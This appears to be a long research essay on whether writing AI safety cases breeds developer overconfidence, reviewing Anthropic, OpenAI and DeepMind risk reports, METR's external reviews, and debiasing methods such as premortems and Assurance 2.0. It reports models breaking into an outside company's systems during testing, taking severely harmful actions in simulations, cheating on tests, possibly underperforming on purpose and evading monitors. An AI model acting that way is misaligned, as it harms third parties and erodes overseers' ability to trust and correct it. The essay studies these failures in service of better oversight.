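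Anthropic had also spent much of the spring improving its security, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The February Risk Report analysed eight main routes to sabotage, none of which was a break-in at an outside company during a test.

Yet one such break-in had already happened in January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August. METR (2026) had agreed with the "very low" rating for that model partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident, but nobody yet knew about the break-in during testing. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned. The company hadn't noticed these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

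These incidents don't refute a low estimate of catastrophic risk, because someone who puts that risk at 0.1% a year could still expect smaller failures like them. In each one, a single model was pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had wider goals, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done. The company had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its released models.

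The incidents are better understood as undermining one of the supporting claims, that checks before release would reveal severe misbehaviour. They make it more likely that the whole argument is unsound, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to raise its rating by one step. Later tests offer only a little reassurance. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

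### Verdicts that leaned towards danger

Developers have also published cautious judgements about their own models. For example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't show that its model was unlikely to help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The question was no clearer in September 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model could give this kind of help, though it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it can. The model passed the company's benchmark on two virology tasks and scored 0.58 on a third test, on which human experts averaged about 0.22. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third scored it zero.

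Anthropic had therefore maintained safeguards for sixteen months against a risk it couldn't demonstrate. This is hard to reconcile with the view that developers who have to argue for safety always convince themselves. It fits the other two views better. The company tried to argue that its model was safe and found the argument wasn't good enough, as defenders of safety cases would hope. The stricter safeguards were also achievable, so admitting that the argument fell short didn't threaten the company as a long pause would have.

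OpenAI similarly announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It had concluded this only the night before.

OpenAI explained that a model meets this standard if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI released the model the same day, with stronger protections.

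OpenAI was willing to publish an alarming finding about Astra and delay its release because of it. But "Critical" describes what the model can do, not how much risk remains once the protections are in place. If OpenAI is overconfident about Astra, it is probably overconfident about the protections. The finding also harmed OpenAI much less than it might have, because it delayed the launch by weeks rather than preventing it. The rating may even attract some customers.

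Google DeepMind's safety case about hidden goals, by contrast, leaned towards overconfidence. Outside reviewers found gaps in it, but these don't show that the model could pursue such goals, so the conclusion that it couldn't may still be right. That conclusion is also hard to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because OpenAI was rating an ability and Anthropic usually rates the risk that remains after safeguards.

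### Why the record cannot show the effect of writing

Anthropic's ratings became less reassuring over a year in which it wrote a series of risk documents. If writing them steadily made people more confident of safety, one might expect the ratings to have become more reassuring. But Anthropic's models also became much more capable that year, and serious failures came to light, so the ratings might have become less reassuring sooner if it hadn't written the documents.

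The cases are also too few to reveal a pattern. Anthropic has since corrected one of the four ratings in its February Risk Report. If careful authors got 10% of such ratings wrong and overconfident authors got 30% wrong, the chance of exactly one error in four would be about 29% for the careful authors and 41% for the overconfident ones. A single correction is therefore only slight evidence of overconfidence. The other three ratings may also contain errors that nobody has found, and the same company made all four with much the same methods.

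No developer appears to have published risk estimates that its staff sealed before drafting. If staff had recorded private estimates in January, before drafting the February report, we could see whether they became surer as they wrote. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the pilot report and working with its reviewers led them to revise their account of the dangers substantially, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. That is decent evidence that the process improved their thinking, but they don't say whether it left them more or less sure that the risk was very low.

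There is also no comparable developer that had the same evidence but wrote no risk report. Companies that publish little may look better only because outsiders know less about them. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but changed his mind because the company disclosed so many mistakes it could have kept private. If a company that published no risk reports had left its filters off for eleven months, the public might never have found out.

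## Whether outside reviewers correct the author's bias

Anthropic found most of the errors described above itself, but it discovered the break-ins only because OpenAI had reported a similar incident. Outsiders might find such problems sooner, since they didn't write the argument and usually have less to gain from the launch. A few groups have publicly reviewed AI developers' safety arguments, and their work gives some idea of what a reviewer can correct.

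### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a single argument, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind staff clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

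DeepMind's researchers had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and how people are running it. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

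As with the two main claims in Anthropic's pilot report, the researchers could be surer of the conclusion than of either part. But this holds only if severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. If a model could cause that harm without stealth, only the awareness tests would support the conclusion.

The reviewers thought the tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice the same thing, that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get past an automatic monitor.

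They concluded that the results gave "moderate" confirmation that the model is bad at tasks like these, but only "weak" confirmation that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use, where it may have other tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. They didn't attach numbers to these words because they considered the necessary judgements too subjective. Suppose, for example, that the results are twice as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. A reader who started at 50% should then be about 67% sure that the model lacks it, which is a weak basis for a release.

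The reviewers also looked for cases in which severe harm had not required stealth. DeepMind's researchers had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a single faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update had got through ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything.

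This is a good objection to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It is less decisive against an argument about hidden goals, because CrowdStrike's staff made a mistake, whereas a saboteur would have to disguise a deliberate change as one. That takes some stealth, though probably not exceptional stealth. The reviewers' other main example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through faulty software, which is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind hadn't defined one.

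They also wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argue that tests of behaviour can't establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because the model might do badly on purpose. In another, they object that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing who would check the model's work or who could stop it. In the third, which is about the company itself, they say that other safety-critical industries want evidence of how an organisation develops and manages its product, as well as tests of the product.

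The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had ever used the safety case to decide on a release. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests, but may have meant it as a research exercise. The reviewers held it to the standard for a release decision anyway. If it was research, its authors may never have tried to supply some of what the reviewers found missing, such as a description of which teams would use the model, and may never have thought the argument strong enough to justify a release. So the review is a good reason not to rely on the safety case, but it can't show whether anyone at DeepMind was overconfident.

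The reviewers also had a conclusion in mind, since they followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Debaters come to believe the side they have to argue, and there is no obvious reason why critics would be different. Each reviewer wrote down initial doubts after a first reading, and many of the team's eventual findings were already on those lists. DeepMind's argument may have had obvious gaps, or the reviewers may have spent much of the three months elaborating their first impressions. They read the argument separately at first to avoid influencing one another, and they praised it for being clear and unusually open about its weaknesses. But they don't describe assigning anyone to defend it. This matters less for a reader who has both the review and DeepMind's argument, since DeepMind's researchers have already argued the other side.

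### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave it an unredacted text, an internal review and some unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm.

Several of the assumptions concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If trainers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

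This is probably the best public evidence that a reviewer has corrected a developer's beliefs as well as its wording. Anthropic seems to have sincerely believed something false about its own training, and it found out because an outsider asked a specific question. But the correction concerned only one fact, and nobody recorded whether it made the authors think sabotage was more likely. They still published a rating of "very low".

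METR found it harder to check Anthropic's other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, which is only slightly reassuring.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, since the model could have learned to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, but it agreed with the overall risk rating. METR described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" further on, much as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

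The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report within a week, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals.

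The two organisations still disagreed about some important steps in the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, but METR marked itself "uncertain". METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't tested the two in quite the same way. METR took such behaviour as a sign that Anthropic's assessment might be missing other problems, but it again agreed that the overall risk was very low.

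Readers can't fully check how METR reached that view, because it withdrew or downgraded several objections based on information that Anthropic sent privately. In one private disclosure, Anthropic told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

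### A survey that leaned towards "no"

METR's most critical review concerned the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought it could.

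Five of them had originally answered differently. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though this person had never directly answered the question.

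METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Say three of the 16 mistakenly answered "yes" and another three mistakenly answered "no". If the company questions only those who said "yes", it will correct the first three mistakes and miss the other three.

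The survey's wording leaned the same way. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". A label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Employees also knew their answers would help the company decide whether it could rule out a higher level of risk.

These details show much more than a rating such as "very low" about how a developer can collect one-sided evidence, but they don't show whether writing the report caused the problem. Anthropic wanted to know whether it could rule out a threshold, and might have designed the same survey for an internal memo.

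METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. Anthropic's published argument was therefore too weak to support its conclusion. Anthropic may have had better grounds for confidence than it published, because it also gave METR some unpublished evidence that the risk was lower.

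The review led to a small correction, but the rating did not change. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not answered, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Highly capable models include those that could replace the company's researchers, and Anthropic itself decides which models qualify. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

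The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz points out that it didn't ask for one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should next time.

The rules on independence are fairly strict. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. Anthropic also wants people whose reputation gives them a reason to be candid, and it rules out teams that depend "entirely" on AI companies for their success, though a team that gets most of its income from them might still qualify.

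Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. METR had less freedom in its two reviews in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication entirely. There is no sign that the company used this power to soften anything. METR was also allowed to say publicly that it was working on the reviews, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants to get rid of general vetoes.

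The bigger weakness is that the full outside review comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the risk report and made their plans for development and release, though they may have had some informal outside feedback first. Anthropic then sends the report to its board and the trust, has up to a week after that to share it with outside reviewers, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the board sees the report, but its rules don't yet require this.

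In practice, reviews have taken longer. METR received the supporting material on automated research on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May (METR, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. The DeepMind reviewers doubt whether developers under commercial pressure would wait for a review like theirs, and they completed only one round of comments.

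Late reviewers also have evidence that the decision-makers lacked. METR, for example, was reassured by uneventful weeks of public use of Opus 4.6. METR was right to consider this evidence, but its agreement in March doesn't show that Anthropic's confidence was justified in February.

A few weeks without a visible incident may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a visible incident in 10% of months and a safe one in 1%. Two months without an incident should lower a reviewer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%. The evidence is even weaker if a model with hidden goals would wait for a better opportunity. Public use is better evidence about whether a model can automate research, because many people are trying hard to make it do useful work and would probably talk about it if they succeeded.

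### Reviewers who drift towards the client

An honest reviewer can still be biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied how conflicts of interest affect people's public statements and private judgements. They found that people's judgements shifted easily when they were affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The public and private judgements were consistent, so the researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments.

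This resembles what happened to the debaters, except that these people were supposed to be assessing someone else's position. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory of why this happens to professionals such as auditors, who are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, a company can't solve the problem by choosing reviewers with a reputation for honesty.

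METR has no obvious financial reason to please Anthropic, but it does need developers to give it access. It had also worked on the original idea for policies like Anthropic's with Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed. Anthropic's current rules on conflicts of interest would not exclude a former collaborator. METR has agreed with the company's overall rating in all three reviews, possibly because the ratings were right or because its staff shared some of the assumptions behind them. Its criticism of the employee survey is good evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic.

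METR has also tried starting from its own question instead of a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This approach should make it easier for a reviewer to notice a danger that a developer left out. The reviewer can also compare several companies, though she still depends on them for information.

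### What happened when auditors stopped answering to polluters

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that independence matters. Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and they chose and paid their own private auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared plants that kept this system with plants under a new one for two years. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies re-checked a random sample of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

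Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed a much smaller share of plants. The reformed audits also led plants to reduce their pollution.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Gujarat auditors probably knew their readings were false. Readings that cluster just below a limit look more like deliberate misreporting than self-deception. Incentives can work well against deliberate misreporting. If an auditor gains ₹10,000 by passing a plant that exceeds the limit and faces a one-in-five chance of a re-check, a penalty above ₹50,000 means she would lose money on average by lying. The same penalty has much less effect on an auditor who sincerely believes her reading, because she doesn't expect a re-check to contradict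 it.

Random assignment and central payment should help with sincere bias too, since they weaken the auditor's connection with the client. But Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together with the re-checks, so the overall result can't show how much each one contributed.

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an inspector can re-measure a chimney's emissions, so re-checks of an AI risk report would have to cover smaller things, such as whether a test gives the same score when someone else runs it. A second person with access to the survey replies could have found Anthropic's miscounted answer in an afternoon. The random samples of test results that European signatories must supply would allow some of this checking.

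Random assignment would be harder to arrange, because few organisations have the expertise to review a frontier developer and some of them already work closely with one. Central payment looks more practical. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the reviewers and pay them the same fee whatever they concluded. Under Anthropic's rules, the company chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and who pays them is not specified.

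### Whose confidence a review changes

METR's reviews improved the documents. Anthropic revised its arguments, answered many objections and had to correct its account of the survey. METR's review of the February report also gave careful readers good reason to put less trust in the report's rating on automated research.

Readers who miss the reservations in METR's three reviews could end up too confident, because the easiest thing to remember is that METR agreed each time. The Nimrod's independent adviser did much worse, signing off reports it hadn't read, but the customer could still point to an independent signature.

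There is very little evidence about the authors' own confidence, even for the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with their reviewers, though they rejected some criticisms and thought more discussion might have settled others. An author who has answered a dozen objections could reasonably feel more confident in the remaining claims, but could also become overconfident in them.

Tetlock's experiments suggest that expecting a review may affect an author more than the review itself, if she knows about it before she forms an opinion. The team that wrote the pilot report knew it was practising for outside review. But under Anthropic's current rules, a team writing a risk report may not know whether anyone outside the company will review it, because that can depend on what the team concludes about the model and how much the company later redacts.

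METR has already arranged private interviews with Anthropic's staff, so it could easily ask a report's authors for confidential risk estimates before and after METR reviews the report. If the authors rewrote half the argument but their estimates didn't change, the review would have corrected the report without making them less confident.

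## Whether assigned critics and counter-arguments reduce overconfidence

A developer can have its safety case challenged without waiting for outsiders to object. It can ask the people who wrote the case to argue against it, appoint a colleague to attack it, pay people to defeat its main claim, or have two teams argue opposite cases in front of someone who belongs to neither. Researchers have tested several of these arrangements, often on students and for an hour or two. Many of the studies measured how confident people felt or how much they discussed, which is easier than finding out whether they ended up closer to the truth.

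### Asking authors why they might be wrong

The easiest method is to have an author list reasons against her conclusion before she settles on it. In two psychology experiments published in 1984, people who had to consider the opposite of what they believed were less biased in weighing evidence on social issues and in testing their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible helped less. An engineer told to be objective probably thinks she already is, but asking her whether she would have trusted a test if the model had failed it at least gives her something specific to do.

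The method also seems to reduce anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first figure they hear. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by a misleading figure if they first listed arguments against it. Someone updating a risk report could list arguments against the previous report's estimate before deciding how much to change it.

The wording of the question may matter too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses probability estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they thought a statement was true. If AI developers share this tendency, they will give a more reassuring answer when asked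 how likely it is that a model *cannot* help a novice make a weapon than when asked how likely it is that it *can*. A company could test this by asking half its staff the first question and the rest the second. If the first half say there is a 90% chance that it can't, and the second half say there is a 25% chance that it can, which implies a 75% chance that it can't, the wording accounts for roughly 15 percentage points.

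Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, but they were giving quick answers to a survey rather than defending months of work. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes a forecasting tournament in which an hour of training halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the next year. It also describes training that helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. If a company's engineers already overestimate a risk, teaching them to doubt themselves could therefore make their judgement worse.

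### Imagining that the system has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary review, where people ask what *might* go wrong. The leader announces the failure, everyone privately writes down every cause they can think of, and they take turns reading out one cause at a time until the leader has a full list. For the chatbot, the leader might say that it is a year after release and a novice has used the model to make a biological weapon.

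In a premortem, people are free to mention things they had kept to themselves. In one of Klein's examples, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that a military team's software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

In *The premortem*, Collins considers the academic evidence for premortems thin. In a 1989 study, people who imagined that an event had already happened listed about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't check whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrongly cited the study as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

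Premortems lower confidence, at least for a while. In an experiment Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks, either alone or alongside its advantages. But when the students then suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a fairly large drop in confidence among 53 students who were judging a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups lost no more confidence than individuals did, so an engineer might get much of the benefit by doing the exercise alone.

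In the most relevant study, which Collins describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at spotting dangers that planners had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This suggests that premortems could help AI developers find hazards missing from their safety cases.

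But people may explain an imagined failure by causes they can't do anything about. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted outcomes such as basketball results or their own success in reaching a health goal. Premortems made people less confident but also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not lead them to do more to improve their results. An AI engineer might similarly write that an attack succeeded because a hostile government gave the attacker a laboratory, rather than because her own team never tested the model with web search. A leader could require everyone to name at least one cause that the company could have prevented.

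### Appointed critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's preferred option, whatever their own view. Having one seems to be better than having no critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* likewise describes past studies in which groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on expert advice without built-in conflict.

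A sincere critic appears to be even better than an assigned one. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth separated the effect of a critic's sincerity from that of the arguments. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive and exchanged views with others, whose contributions the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one of these others disagreed with everyone else. He was supposedly either giving his real opinion or playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, but his arguments were the same in both cases.

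When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced the devil's advocate had mostly thought of more support for their original view. An appointed critic can therefore do more harm than good if the people she challenges become more confident and their managers hear only that the safety case survived a challenge.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one believed the view she was arguing for and that another did not, and it didn't know what the third believed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Even a critic who believes what she says may lose some of her influence if everyone knows a manager told her to say it.

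*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were divided, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing a one-sided search for information, and confidence helped explain why.

Real dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups choose one of four job candidates. The facts were divided among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand were more likely to choose the best candidate, even if none of them had initially favoured that person. A worried engineer may therefore be worth listening to even if her worry is mistaken.

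Not all the evidence favours real dissent over appointed critics, since few of these studies compare the two directly. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that a devil's advocate improved decisions when information was scattered, but also increased personal conflict. That conflict could be a serious problem at a company where the critic and the author have to work together on the next model. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

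### Two teams arguing opposite cases

A company can also use dialectical inquiry, in which people develop two opposing plans or sets of assumptions and debate them before anyone decides. This isn't clearly better than having a single critic, or devil's advocate. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

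Debate can bring more facts into a discussion without improving the decision. In a related experiment, reported in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006), 28 groups of three students made a series of choices, for example between apartments. In half the groups, each student argued for every option in turn, for three minutes at a time. These groups mentioned 60% of the available facts, compared with 53% in groups that talked freely, but their decisions were not significantly better.

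In three of the four tasks, each student's own facts favoured the wrong option, and groups could find the right one only by pooling what they knew. Groups chose the right option 7% of the time, while picking at random would have been right a third of the time. In 74 of the 81 cases where one option began with the most support, the group chose that option. With only 28 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the students who argued the opposing cases had already picked a favourite and also made the decision, which is a good reason to give that decision to someone else.

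Courts hear from an advocate for each side. Barrett and colleagues, who compare developers to defence lawyers, expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, at least substantially. The debating competitions offer some support for this, because people assigned to opposite sides shifted their beliefs towards their own side by about the same amount.

But the two sides at an AI company will rarely be equally matched. The people who wrote the safety case may have had months and full access to the model, and the critics only a week. Suppose the evidence warrants 60% confidence that a model is safe. Arguing for safety has raised the writers' confidence to 80%, while arguing against it has lowered the critics' confidence only to 55%, because they have had less time to get attached to their case. A decision-maker who averages the two figures will be 67.5% confident, which is still too high. She would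 do better to find out which steps in the argument the two sides disagree about and ask what would settle each disagreement.

### Keeping a record of every doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for counter-arguments part of preparing a safety case. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the people writing the case first argue that the system is safe. They and others then look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, someone decides whether the company can accept the doubts that remain.

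Defeaters can target an argument's claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer cites a low test score to argue that its chatbot is safe. A critic might contradict the claim by getting the model to give a novice usable instructions, or discredit the evidence by showing that the testers recorded the score wrongly. She might also accept the score but show that the test was too unlike real laboratory work to support the claim. Only the first of these is evidence that the model is dangerous, but any of them can leave the developer without a good argument that it is safe.

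The team must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record it as a residual doubt whose risk someone explicitly accepts. Until they do, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, including the top-level one. Under this rule, the fire hazard that the Nimrod's engineers left open would have made the whole safety case unsupported. A team could still cheat by calling the hazard "tolerable", but someone would have to put their name to that judgement.

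Barrett and colleagues want the people who write a safety case to search it for defeaters first, using premortems and checklists. Coworkers who didn't work on it search next, followed by outsiders, and the writers revise the argument after each round. By the end, the critics may have enough material for a counter-case. As evidence that this can work, Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

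Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should merely restore the original confidence of a safety case's authors or raise it. The answer probably depends on how many problems the authors found compared with how many they expected. If they expected three serious problems, found three and fixed them, they should be more confident than before, but if they found ten, they should suspect that they have missed others.

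### Putting numbers on the doubts

Assurance 2.0 also offers ways to combine doubts into a single figure. Barrett and colleagues use a made-up example in which an AI company promises to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take its model offline within a week. They give these steps a 60%, 90% and 80% chance of being completed on time. If the steps are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all three succeed is about 43% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the steps may be connected, adding up the doubts instead (40% + 10% + 20% = 70%) gives a chance of at least 30%.

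The arithmetic is sound, but it needs trustworthy inputs. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most of the methods' inventors had offered only an example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from nine of the twelve, often by slightly changing the inventor's own example. They worry that decision-makers could trust nonsense because the calculation looks rigorous, and they want much better evidence before anyone relies on such figures to approve a critical system.

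Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid these problems because they apply it only to arguments that have passed a logical check and combine the figures cautiously. But they concede that the final percentage means little in itself, and they recommend using it to compare arguments or decide where more work would help. In the cyberattack example, the company should work on detection first, but it should not release the model just because later work raises the total above 90%.

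Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing human experts with 50 copies of a language model, assigned to 40 specialist roles. On 100 forecasting questions, the copies' combined estimates were better calibrated than those of a well-known forecasting community. The copies rated seven of eight possible defeaters in a cyberattack safety case as 62% to 73% likely to hold, and gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated the exercise. This consistency is only mildly reassuring, because copies of one model probably share the same blind spots. But a model can at least produce objections cheaply and, unlike a colleague, doesn't have to work with the author afterwards.

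### How a decision-maker's estimate should move

The chatbot example shows how a counter-case should affect someone who wrote neither argument. The decision-maker starts out 60% sure that the model cannot give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. The decision-maker then reads about a trial in which novices who used the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices who used an ordinary search engine.

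To weigh this evidence, she needs to know how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The authors say 90% and 15%, so the result favours their claim by six to one. All the figures are invented.

| What the decision-maker hears | How she weighs it | Her confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 60% |
| The authors' trial found no benefit from the model | Six times as likely if the claim is true | 90% |
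| The critics reply that the novices had only one afternoon and no add-on tools | The same result is now only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true | 69% |
| The critics add tools, and the model guides a novice through one of the hardest steps | Three times as likely if the claim is false | 43% |
| The authors reply that an expert wrote the novice's prompts | Only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false | 60% |

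The critics' first objection is that the trial would probably have found no benefit even if the model could help, since a novice can't learn much in an afternoon. This lowers her confidence by 21 points, though it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. However good the objection is, it shouldn't lower her confidence below 60%, where it was before she heard about the trial. Only evidence against the claim should lower it further, and the critics' own test provides that.

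Her confidence ends where it started, 30 points lower than if she had read only the safety case. The exercise was still useful, because she now knows that the argument depends on what novices can do with more time, better tools and prompts they have written themselves. She can delay the release and ask for a trial that tests this.

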